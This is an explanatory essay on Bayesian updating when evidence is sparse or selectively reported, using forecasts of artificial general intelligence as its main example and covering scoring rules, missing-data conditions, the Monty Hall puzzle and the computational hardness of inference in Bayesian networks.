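# Bayesian updating on forecasts that are hard to test, with general AI as the main case

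## What Bayes' rule asks of a long-range forecast

Bayesian updating is a method for revising beliefs in light of new evidence. A person starts with a probability for some claim, then adjusts it according to how strongly the claim predicted the evidence. Statisticians and philosophers of science use the method widely. It works best when the relevant numbers are on record and the outcome follows soon.

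Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does nearly all cognitive work as well as people do, have neither advantage. AGI may be decades away, it will arrive at most once, and much of the relevant information is unavailable to the forecaster. People still make these forecasts, and others base plans on them. How should someone who accepts Bayes' rule revise such a forecast when she cannot do the full calculation?

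### Degrees of belief and how to revise them

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree: someone who is 80% confident of rain has a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms that most Bayesians accept. One is that credences should obey the laws of probability, so that the credences in a complete set of rival possibilities sum to 1. The other is conditionalisation: on learning E and nothing more, your new probability for H should be your old probability for H given E. In symbols,

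P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Updating on E means setting the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiplying the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The factor is the same for all the remaining possibilities because E is true in each of them, so it gives no reason to favor one over another. If one of them was twice as probable as another before the update, it should still be twice as probable afterward.

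A well-known argument for obeying the laws of probability uses bets. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns the same if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and collects $100, so she loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers have extended the argument to conditionalisation, the practice of updating credences by Bayes' rule. Critics reply that a confident person may simply dislike betting.

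For working purposes the most convenient version of the rule uses odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

The prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior is its probability after. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

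Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a probability of 20% (this and later AGI figures are illustrative). Her odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. She then sees evidence that is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. Her odds double to 0.5, a probability of about 33%. Counting 100 equally likely futures gives the same result. AGI arrives by 2040 in 20 of them and not in the other 80. If the evidence appears in 60% of the 20 and 30% of the 80, it appears in 12 futures with AGI by 2040 and 24 without. The updated probability is therefore 12 out of 36, or one third.

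The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) applies the rule to real mortality figures. About 0.9% of the Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died that year. People of 75 and over made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who survived. Learning that a randomly chosen American was in that age group multiplies the odds of death by about ten, which raises the probability from 0.9% to 8.2%. Anyone can look these numbers up, and doctors can do much the same for a screening test whose error rates they know. When people agree on the likelihoods, any remaining disagreement is about the prior.

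Forecasters of AGI also disagree about the likelihoods. Nobody can observe many worlds in which AGI arrived by 2040 and count how many showed a given test result in 2026. P(E | not-H) is especially hard to estimate, because not-H covers every way the future could go without AGI by 2040, including ways no one has thought of. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere suspects that the true hypothesis is often missing from those AI forecasters consider. His example is the rise of large language models, which most observers failed to predict, including a research institute devoted to the dangers of AI. Bayes' rule can't supply a missing hypothesis, because it only redistributes probability among those already under consideration.

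### All the evidence, and the facts nobody has seen

The words "and nothing more" in the rule for conditionalisation matter because leaving out evidence can change the answer. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1966) illustrates this with a puzzle in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*. Jones is between fifty and sixty, and people of that age have some probability r of living another fifteen years. Jones is also between fifty-five and sixty-five, and for that group the probability is s, which is lower. The two facts therefore give different answers. The standard reply is that each calculation leaves out one of the facts, and that the group to use is people between fifty-five and sixty, since both facts are true of Jones.

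This reply relies on the principle that a person should conditionalise her degrees of belief on her total evidence, as Gerhard Schurz states it in *The requirement of total evidence*. Rudolf Carnap, who worked on the logic of induction from the 1940s, called it the Requirement of Total Evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that he counted it as part of the methodology of induction.

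Suppes distrusted Carnap's requirement. He pointed out that people forecast the weather without listing their evidence, and that statisticians often leave out some of their data because using all of it is too unwieldy. A friend of Jones could never write down everything she knows that bears on his health. Suppes preferred to say that each piece of information about Jones's age produces its own set of probabilities, so r and s belong to different sets and do not contradict each other. But a life insurer still needs something like Carnap's requirement to decide which set to use.

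A forecaster of AGI breaks the requirement to use all her evidence if she updates on one striking test score but ignores the failed projects and slow sales she has read about. She also breaks it if she doesn't account for how she learned of the score, since companies choose which results to publish.

Total evidence covers what the forecaster has learned. Facts she has not learned enter the calculation as well, through the likelihoods. Let E be the news that an AI system has passed a hard test, and let Z be whether the test questions had leaked into its training data, which an outsider usually cannot check. The worry is a real one: Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report evidence of such leaks across widely used tests. (Their survey, for the research organisation RAND, is largely the prose of language models, which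 the researchers checked and revised.) The laws of probability fix how Z comes in:

P(E | H) = Σ_z P(E | H, z) P(z | H).

To find the probability of the evidence if H is true, we take the probability of the evidence for each possible value of Z, weight it by the probability of that value if H is true, and add up the results. Dividing this sum by the same sum with not-H in place of H gives the likelihood ratio.

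Suppose that without a leak, the system would pass with probability 0.5 if AGI is coming by 2040 and 0.1 if it is not. With a leak, it would pass with probability 0.9 either way. Suppose also that a leak is equally probable whether or not AGI is coming by 2040. The forecaster starts at 20%, and her updated probability depends on whether there was a leak, which she has not observed.

| Probability of a leak | P(E given H) | P(E given not-H) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
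|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 56% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 26% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 20% |

The evidence that was "twice as likely" in the earlier example corresponds to the second row, so the number 2 already included a judgement about leaks. A forecaster who takes the test result at face value has in effect chosen the top row, so her calculation includes an assumption about Z even if she never thought about leaks.

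Real cases have many such variables. Twenty unobserved yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations to add up, so the amount of computation is a separate difficulty. Philosophers have also objected more generally that Bayesian norms are too demanding for human beings, since they require infinitely precise credences and certainty about every logical truth. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that an ideal can be worth striving for even if nobody reaches it.

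### Scoring a weather forecaster, and scoring someone who forecasts AGI

If a forecaster cannot do the whole calculation, one might still judge her by results. Weather forecasting shows how well that can work. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for the forecasters of the US Weather Bureau. For each possible outcome, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. Add these up, and average over all the forecasts. For a forecast of 70% rain on a day when it rains, the score is

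(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18.

Had the day stayed dry, the score would have been 0.98. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. (Many later writers count only one of the two terms, which halves every figure.)

Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their opinion. A forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 if she says so, where lower is better, and 0.60 if she says rain is certain. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

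That second forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. It is valuable, and Brier checked for it in a series of 85 forecasts. The results suggested to him that the forecaster who made them should adjust her scale. But a person can be well calibrated while knowing nothing beyond the average, so the score also rewards probabilities near 0 and 1 when they turn out right.

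All of this requires many outcomes. A weather forecaster gets one every day, but someone who gives a 33% chance of AGI by 2040 gets only one, after many years. If AGI arrives by then, she will score 0.89 and a rival who said 5% will score about 1.8. If it does not, she will score 0.22 and the rival almost 0. One of them will score better either way, but this one result will be weak evidence of who reasoned better from what they knew in 2026.

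Sempere stresses the long wait for results, because it leaves forecasters few chances to predict, check and improve. He also gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year, which takes fifty years to occur on average. Until it happens, a forecaster who correctly says 2% has a worse record than one who says zero. After 49 years without a catastrophe, their total penalties on Brier's scale are about 0.04 and 0. If it comes in year fifty, the totals become 1.96 and 2.00, so even then the scores barely separate the forecaster who was right from the one who thought the catastrophe impossible.

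Some outcomes also arrive too late to be of use. Sempere notes that nobody could collect on a correct prediction that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Good outcomes distort the incentives too, since a prize for predicting unimaginable wealth is worth little to people who already have it.

Past performance can't fill the gap either. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI experts, however well they know the systems, have no track record of predicting AGI itself, which makes calibration difficult.

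### What "AGI by 2040" could mean

However long we wait, we can't score a forecast of AGI without knowing what counts as AGI. Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster, Misha Yagudin, could recall at least five ways of making "human-level AGI" precise enough to forecast. Sarma and colleagues collect a longer list, which includes two senses of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). The looser one comes from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and the stricter one from the AI Impacts project's surveys of AI researchers. From here on, HLMI means the stricter one unless otherwise noted.

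| Term | What would have to be true by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | AI systems can do most economically valuable work at or above human level |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
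| Cognitive equivalence | AI matches a well-educated adult across ten areas such as reasoning and memory |
| Transformative AI | AI has caused a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution |

These are different propositions, and the laws of probability constrain the probabilities a forecaster can give them. A machine that does every task better than any worker also does most professions as well as a typical worker, so HLMI as AI Impacts defines it cannot be more probable by 2040 than HLMI as Müller and Bostrom define it. In other pairs, neither proposition implies the other. For example, a system could beat the best experts at cognitive work and still be unable to fix a roof. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, which might come long after the machines are built or might come from machines that fall short of AGI.

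The lag between a capability and its economic effects could be long. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), the date when it is widely used, and the date when productivity or employment visibly changes. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, though software spreads faster than wiring. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

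The strength of the evidence also depends on the choice of definition. A system's success on a difficult reasoning test might double the odds of cognitive equivalence by 2040 but barely change the odds of an economic transformation. So the 20% in the worked example and the likelihood ratio of 2 have no definite meaning until the forecaster says which row of the table she means.

A forecaster lacks most of the likelihoods that Bayes' rule requires and many of the facts behind them, and forecasters disagree about what to do next. Some keep Bayes' rule as the standard and look for approximations that a person or a computer can manage. Others start from base rates, meaning how often comparable things have happened before, and adjust for a few facts about the present case. Modellers identify the steps or quantities that the arrival of general AI depends on, assign probabilities to them, and derive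 a date. Others treat expert opinions as evidence and judge how much weight they deserve. Some forecasters give a range or a set of scenarios instead of a single probability.

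## What goes wrong when relevant data are missing

A forecaster who reads that an AI system has passed a hard test learns that the system passed. She also learns that someone told her so, and Bayes' rule requires her to condition on that too. Let E be the pass and R the report of it, and suppose that the company that built the system never reports a pass that did not happen. Then

P(R | H) / P(R | not-H) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(R | E, H) / P(R | E, not-H)].

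The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio for the pass itself. The second corrects for reporting by comparing how likely the company is to report a pass, once it has one, if H is true and if H is false. A forecaster who updates on E alone assumes that this correction equals 1. Whether this assumption is justified depends on the missing-data mechanism, the process that determines which facts reach her.

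### The Monty Hall puzzle

A game show puzzle makes the mistake easy to see. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He opens door 3, reveals a goat, and asks whether she wants to switch to door 2.

She might reason that the car is not behind door 3, so doors 1 and 2 now have a probability of 1/2 each. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), call this naive conditioning. It leaves out part of what she learned, which is that a host who never opens her door and never reveals the car opened door 3. If he tosses a fair coin whenever he has a choice, 600 shows will on average go like this:

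| Car behind | Shows | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Door 2 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Door 3 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The host opens door 3 in 300 shows, and the car is behind door 1, the contestant's choice, in 100 of them. Her door therefore still has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, and switching doubles her chance of winning.

The coin toss is an extra assumption. If the host prefers door 3 and opens it whenever he can, he opens it in 400 shows, and the car is behind door 1 in half of them. Naive conditioning then gives the right answer when he opens door 3. It fails badly when he opens door 2, because he does that only if the car is behind door 3. If he prefers door 2 instead, he opens door 3 only if the car is behind door 2. So when he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind the contestant's door can be anything from 0 to 1/2,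 depending on a habit of the host's that she cannot see.

Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, compares the Monty Hall puzzle with a version in which the host opens one of the two goat doors at random before the contestant has told him her choice. If her door is still closed, 1/2 is the correct probability that the car is behind it, because the host was equally likely to open the door he did whether the car was behind her door or the other closed one.

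Naive conditioning gives an even stranger result in a related puzzle about three prisoners. The authorities will execute two of them, and prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die. Whichever name he hears, naive conditioning lowers his estimate of his own risk from 2/3 to 1/2. He could have predicted this drop before asking, so the answer can't be the reason for it.

Grünwald and Halpern attribute the contestant's error to the set of possibilities she used. She conditioned on a list of places where the car might be, when she needed a list that paired each place with what the host might do. Ordinary conditioning gives the right answer on this longer list, which Grünwald and Halpern call the sophisticated space. But the longer list is often hard to write down. The reasoner may not know the probabilities, or even everything the other party might have said, and she may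 realise only after hearing the message that she needs the list. Few AGI forecasters, for example, have a list of every announcement a laboratory could have made this year, with a probability for each.

### When the reporting process can be ignored

Statisticians have looked for conditions under which the shorter list is good enough. Donald Rubin proposed one in 1976 for tables of data with gaps, called "missing at random". Under this condition, the probability of a given pattern of gaps may depend on the visible values but, given those, does not depend on the hidden ones.

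In Jaeger's example, doctors give every patient one medical test, and give a second test only to those who test positive on the first. Whether the second result is missing depends on the first result, which is on record, and not on what the second test would have found, so the data are missing at random. If doctors threw away second results that they found embarrassing, the data would not be missing at random.

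Daniel Heitjan and Rubin extended the idea in 1991 to observations that narrow down the truth without settling it, such as the decade of someone's birth. Let U be a set of possibilities, and suppose the reasoner hears that the truth lies in U. The process satisfies coarsening at random (CAR) if

P(report U | x) = P(report U | x′)

for every x and x′ in U that have positive probability. In other words, the chance of hearing this report must be the same whichever of the possibilities in U is the true one. Naive conditioning gives the right answer for every possible report exactly when CAR holds.

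Grünwald and Halpern proved that coarsening at random (CAR) is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible reports never overlap, meaning that no two of them can both be true. An outside body meets this standard if it commits to publishing a system's exact score, whatever the score turns out to be. A forecaster can then condition on the score and ignore how she learned it.

When reports overlap, CAR is often impossible. It requires each report to have a fixed probability of being made whenever it is true. Let g₂ be the probability that Monty Hall opens door 2 when there is a goat behind it, and g₃ the same for door 3. He always opens exactly one door, so

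- if the car is behind door 1, g₂ + g₃ = 1;
- if it is behind door 2, g₃ = 1;
- if it is behind door 3, g₂ = 1.

The last two lines make the sum in the first line equal 2, so CAR fails whatever the host's habits are. Grünwald and Halpern show that CAR also fails whenever there are two possible reports that are sometimes, but not always, both true. They give a similar test for larger sets of reports, and in many cases the equations have no solution unless some possibilities have zero probability. They base their judgement that CAR "holds rather infrequently" on these results and did not count real cases.

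A company that announces its passes but not its failures also violates CAR. It is always silent after a failure, so CAR would require it to be always silent after a pass too, and it would then never announce anything. A forecaster who hears nothing is therefore mistaken to leave her probability unchanged.

If there are finitely many possibilities, she cannot find out from the reports alone whether CAR holds. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that any pattern of reports is then compatible with some process that satisfies CAR. Grünwald and Halpern add that such a process may require her to give zero probability to things she had good reason to think possible. CAR can therefore be implausible given what she already believes, even though no number of reports can refute it.

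Medical trials have the same problem. Some patients drop out before anyone measures how the drug affected them, and if their results are missing at random, the patients who stayed are a fair guide to everyone. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real study in which physicians judged that the drug had affected the dropouts very differently. Nothing in the data on the remaining patients could have told them that. (Surveys of experts face the same difficulty when the people who reply differ from those who don't.)

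### Which processes satisfy the condition

CAR does hold for some familiar kinds of measurement. For example, several instruments might each divide the possibilities into groups that don't overlap. If someone picks an instrument without regard to the truth and reports the group it indicates, CAR always holds. It still holds when we are uncertain how the person picks, because a finite mixture of CAR processes is itself a CAR process, as *An algorithmic and a geometric characterization of Coarsening At Random* notes.

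Jaeger asked whether other natural processes satisfy CAR, and considered two properties. A process is honest if it uses no more information about the truth than it finally reveals. It is robust if it still satisfies CAR when the probabilities of its random steps change, provided that nothing possible becomes impossible or the reverse. He proved that honest processes and robust CAR processes each produce exactly the patterns of data that come from choosing an instrument at random. Statisticians call such data coarsened completely at random.

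Any other CAR process depends on a numerical coincidence. For example, the host who opens a door before hearing the contestant's choice satisfies CAR only if he opens each door exactly half of the time that it has a goat behind it. Suppose he tosses a coin and opens the lower-numbered goat door on heads and the higher-numbered one on tails. CAR holds if the coin is fair. If it lands heads 60% of the time, then when door 2 opens, the car is behind door 1 with probability 0.6 and behind door 3 with probability 0.4.

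A forecaster can ask whether anyone looked at a published result before deciding whether to publish it. Nobody did if an outside body chooses its tests in advance and publishes every score. A company that reads its scores before deciding what to announce bases that decision on information that forecasters can't see when it stays silent. Coarsening at random (CAR) could then hold for the company's announcements only by a coincidence that the forecaster has no reason to expect.

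### One success out of ten

Suppose again that a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 20% probability. A system has a 60% chance of passing a certain kind of test if AGI is coming by then, and a 30% chance if it is not. If a laboratory runs one test and reports the result whatever it is, a pass doubles the forecaster's odds and raises her probability to 33%.

Suppose the laboratory runs ten such tests, whose results are independent once we know whether AGI is coming. If any succeed, it reports one success, chosen at random. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%, if AGI is coming, and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2%, if it is not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, so the report raises her probability from 20% to about 20.5%.

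| Tests run | P(a success to report, given H) | P(a success to report, given not-H) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 2.00 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.510 | 1.65 | 29.2% |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.657 | 1.42 | 26.3% |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.832 | 1.19 | 22.9% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.972 | 1.03 | 20.5% |

The formula at the start of the section explains the drop. Suppose the system succeeded on any one of the ten tests. If AGI is coming, there are probably several other successes, so the chance that the laboratory picks this one to report is about 1 in 6. If AGI is not coming, there are fewer successes to choose from, and the chance is about 1 in 3. The correction for reporting is the ratio of these chances, about 0.51, which almost exactly cancels the ratio of 2 for the success itself.

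The forecaster may learn little from the report, but the other nine results would be very informative. If the laboratory published all ten and six were successes, her probability would rise to 63%. If only three were, it would fall to about 4%. Under this policy, the laboratory publishes nothing only if all ten tests failed, so its silence would also be strong evidence and would cut her probability to about 0.1%.

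Small changes in the policy also matter. Suppose the laboratory reports its first success and mentions that this was its third test. The forecaster can infer that the first two tests failed, so her probability of AGI drops to 14%, even though the report is true and a success on its own is evidence for AGI.

All these figures assume that she knows the policy. Usually she doesn't.

### Allowing every reporting process

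One option is to consider every process that could have produced the report, update under each, and keep the whole range of answers. de Cooman and Zaffalon develop a method of this kind in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*. They start with ordinary probabilities for the facts and assume nothing about how the facts turn into reports except which reports are possible in which circumstances. Their "conservative updating rule" is the version for classifying cases with some attributes missing, such as diagnosing a patient when a test result is missing.

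In their opening example, 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects it without error. One patient's result is missing. If nothing is known about how results go missing, the probability that she is ill could be anything from 0 to 1. She is certainly ill if the clinic loses only positive results, and certainly well if it loses only negative ones. We therefore can't assume that she is still 99% likely to be healthy.

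The width of the forecaster's range depends on what she is willing to assume about the laboratory, for example when it reports a success without identifying the test.

| What the forecaster assumes | Posterior |
|---|---|
| The laboratory ran ten tests and always reports a success if it has one | 20.5% |
| It ran between one and ten tests, the number has nothing to do with H, and it always reports a success if it has one | 20.5% to 33% |
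| The same, except that the number of tests may depend on H | 13% to 45% |
| It may keep quiet about its successes for reasons she knows nothing about | 0% to 100% |

The first row is a single figure because every set of results that could lead to the report is certain to lead to it. De Cooman and Zaffalon prove that, for someone who knows nothing more about the process, this is the only case in which naive conditioning is justified. Here she must condition on "at least one of the ten tests succeeded", which is weaker than "this test succeeded". In the third row, laboratories might run more tests when AGI is close because they have more money, or fewer because the outcome seems obvious, so the report could raise or lower the probability that AGI is close. The last row follows from another of their theorems. If no state of affairs makes a report certain, a person who allows every possible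 process can conclude only that one of the states compatible with the report is the true one, whatever her prior was.

### Preparing for the worst process

A range is awkward for someone who has to give one number. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) keeps a single probability by treating the problem as a game. One player sees the truth and chooses which true message to send. The other sees only the message, states probabilities, and receives a penalty that depends on how far they were from the truth. The sender tries to maximize the average penalty, and the receiver uses a minimax method, choosing the probabilities that minimize it against the worst possible sender.

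In the Monty Hall problem, the method with the Brier score as the penalty gives a probability of 1/3 to the contestant's own door and 2/3 to the other closed door. A problem with the same structure could easily come up in AI forecasting. A forecaster knows that a system passed at least one of two tests, and she thinks it equally likely that it passed both, only the first, or only the second. The company announces one pass, on the first test. By the same reasoning, she should give "both" a probability of 1/3 and "only the first" 2/3.

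These probabilities give her an average Brier penalty of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for naive conditioning, which assigns 1/2 to each. Both averages stay the same however the company chooses which pass to announce. If she knew that the company always announces the first test when it can, she could reduce her average penalty to 0.33. But if she believed this and the company in fact always preferred the second test, her average would be 0.83. The minimax answer gives up some accuracy to protect against that kind of error.

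Van Ommen and colleagues accept that senders rarely try to be as uninformative as possible, giving the examples of newspapers, which want sales, and companies, which want to present their performance in the best light. They also accept that the method may look too pessimistic to a Bayesian. They reply that using it amounts to adopting a particular prior about how the sender picks messages, and that many Bayesians would have chosen the same prior in simple cases such as Monty Hall.

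The method also has limits that matter for AI. It needs a complete list of the possible messages. In some problems the answer depends on the penalty, so Brier's score and a logarithmic score lead to different probabilities for the same evidence. Van Ommen and colleagues identify broad classes of problems in which this doesn't happen.

The worst-case method may also fail to pick out a single probability. Suppose our laboratory ran just one test and may stay silent whatever the result. In the worst case it always stays silent, which leaves the forecaster with her prior. Because a reported success never occurs in the worst case, the method only loosely limits her response to one. With a logarithmic penalty, it requires only that, after a reported success, she give "success and AGI by 2040" at least its prior probability of 12% and "success and no AGI by 2040" at least its prior probability of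 24%. Any probability of AGI by 2040 from 12% to 76% would meet these requirements.

### Do cautious rules conclude too little?

De Cooman and Zaffalon defend a rule that will strike most people as useless, since it turns a 99% chance of good health into complete ignorance because a test result went missing. They argue that the wide range of probabilities follows from knowing nothing about how results go missing, and that the remedy is to find out. They point out that anything the doctor learns about this will narrow the range and can't contradict it.

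But the doctor usually knows something about how the clinic loses results. For a missing result to raise the probability of disease from 1% to 50%, the clinic would have to be 99 times as likely to lose a positive result as a negative one. If she is confident that it is at most ten times as likely to lose one kind as the other, the probability stays between 0.1% and about 9%, which is still a useful range.

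Their treatment of Monty Hall is open to a similar objection. They conclude that the contestant should remain undecided about switching, because one possible host makes the two doors equally good. But no possible host makes switching worse. They recognise this by saying that she "almost-prefers" to switch, meaning that she would switch if paid any amount, however small. A contestant who simply wants the car has a good reason to switch, and a rule that leaves her undecided doesn't account for it. Indecision is much easier to defend if the host is also free to open no door at all, because he might then open one only when her first choice was right, to lure her away from the car.

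Later work allows for partial knowledge. Zaffalon and Miranda (2014), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, derive a rule for a reasoner who knows only some things about the process that makes data missing. They argue that she must be neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about that process if her conclusions are to be both reliable and strong enough to use. A forecaster of AGI could apply this by setting limits on the correction for reporting. If she thinks it lies between 1/2 and 2, a success with a likelihood ratio of 2 leaves her somewhere between 20% and 50%. She still has to defend those limits, and she can't tell from the reports alone whether they are right. Whether she should then state a range or choose a number within it is a question that also comes up when no data are missing.

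### Filtered evidence and computation

The examples so far involve only a few possibilities. Abram Demski has argued that, in general, no computable reasoner (one whose probabilities a program could calculate) can fully handle filtered evidence, meaning evidence that someone else has selected.

One version of this claim has a short proof. Imagine a listener who hears a speaker assert sentences in a formal language of logic, and suppose that she meets four conditions:

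- She gives probability zero to every self-contradictory sentence.
- She is certain that the speaker says only true things.
- She gives at least a small probability to hearing any sentence that is not self-contradictory.
- A program can calculate her probabilities as accurately as anyone likes.

The first two conditions require her to give probability zero to hearing a self-contradictory sentence, and the third requires her to give a positive probability to hearing any other. A program could therefore determine whether a sentence is self-contradictory by running two searches side by side. One search looks for a contradiction. The other computes increasingly accurate estimates of the probability of hearing the sentence, until they show that it is above zero. One of the searches must eventually succeed. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can settle this question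 for every sentence, so no listener can meet all four conditions.

The proof shows only that the conditions are incompatible. A listener who gives up one of them might still do well, for example by allowing that the speaker sometimes makes mistakes. A critic can also say that the first condition causes most of the difficulty, since it already demands perfect logic. If the listener gives every sentence that is not self-contradictory some chance of being true, no program can compute her probabilities, even if nobody ever speaks to her.

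Nobody has proved that this limit affects forecasts of AGI. With ten tests and a known reporting policy, a forecaster can calculate the update on a pocket calculator. In practice, forecasters more often lack ordinary facts, such as how many tests the laboratory ran and whether it would have reported a failure.

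## First view: keep Bayes' rule as the standard and approximate it

The arrival of AGI depends on many things besides one laboratory's test results, including investment, chip production, research and regulation, and these affect one another. Applying Bayes' rule to all of them at once can require more arithmetic than any computer can do.

One response is to keep Bayes' rule as the standard of good reasoning and approximate it as closely as time allows. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky holds a strong version of this view. In *Against strong bayesianism*, Richard Ngo quotes him as claiming that probability theory will explain both the successes and failures of any shortcut a person uses.

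### From 10³⁰ numbers to 800

Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, and a hundred can combine in about 10³⁰ ways. A forecaster who gave each combination a probability could answer any question about these facts by adding up the probabilities of the relevant combinations. At a billion additions a second, a laptop could add up all the probabilities for thirty facts in about a second, but it would need about 40 trillion years for a hundred. Nobody could supply that many probabilities anyway.

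Most facts depend directly on only a few others, and a Bayesian network takes advantage of this. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the ones it directly depends on, called its parents. The arrows never lead back to where they started. The probability of a complete combination is then a product with one term for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

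A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. A network of a hundred yes-or-no variables, each with at most three parents, therefore needs at most 800. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for Belief Networks is NP-hard*, notes that in many cases a network's size grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

A small network shows how the updating works. The probabilities are illustrative.

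| Variable | Probability |
|---|---|
| F: funding for AI stays high | 0.5 |
| D: companies build many data centers | 0.8 if F, 0.2 if not |
| H: AGI arrives by 2040 | 0.3 if F, 0.1 if not |
| T: a system passes a hard test this year | 0.6 if H, 0.3 if not |

The arrows run from F to D, from F to H, and from H to T. (An arrow need not point from cause to effect, and H doesn't cause this year's test result.) The network needs seven numbers, while a full list of combinations would need fifteen. Before seeing any evidence, the forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a probability of 20%. News of a building boom raises her probability of high funding from 50% to 80%, so her probability of AGI becomes 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 26%. A pass on the test then doubles the odds of AGI, raising its probability to 41%. If she had known from the start that funding would stay high, news of the building boom would not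 have changed her probability of AGI.

The arithmetic is this easy because only one path connects any two variables. Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s, found a fast method for all such networks. Real problems have loops. For example, funding could bring AGI closer both by paying for chips and by attracting researchers. Suermondt and Cooper's *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets* studies a method that fixes the values of enough variables to break every loop. It solves the simpler network for every combination of the fixed values and takes a weighted average. Fixing three yes-or-no variables requires eight rounds of calculation, and fixing thirty requires about a billion. Computer scientists believe that even choosing the best variables to fix takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

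### Why a small network can still be hard

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for every network would also give a fast method for a large class of other problems, including many puzzles and scheduling tasks. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The reason is that a network can represent a logic puzzle (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout) uses a puzzle with three statements, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which asks whether "x₁ or x₂" and x₃ can both be false. A fair coin toss decides whether each statement is true, and other variables in the network work out each "or", "and" and "not". The last variable is true if the tosses solve the puzzle. Only one of the eight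 possible outcomes does, so the probability that the last variable is true is 1/8.

For any puzzle of this type, the probability of the last variable is above zero exactly when a solution exists. Someone who could quickly calculate probabilities in every network could therefore quickly tell whether a given puzzle has a solution. No variable needs more than two parents, so the problem stays hard even when the tables are small.

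The probability of a condition can be hard to calculate even when the condition is easy to satisfy. For example, "A or B, and B or C" is satisfied when all three statements are true. But if a fair coin toss decides whether each statement is true, finding the probability means counting all the outcomes that satisfy the condition, which are five out of eight. Computer scientists believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding one. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that this kind of counting is intractable even for very restricted formulas, including some without "not". For most of these restricted forms, estimating the count is intractable too. Huggins reports that Roth's longer 1996 version extends this to networks, where finding a probability to within a fixed ratio is as hard as exact counting.

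Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, when there is evidence to condition on, even approximating a probability in a Bayesian network to within ten percentage points is NP-hard. Most forecasters would be happy with that accuracy. Unless every NP problem can be solved fast, no fast method can guarantee a maximum error of 49 points on every network, while answering "50%" to every question guarantees a maximum error of 50. Kwisthout notes that the proof needs only one piece of evidence and at most three parents for each variable. Huggins adds that methods using random numbers almost certainly can't do better.

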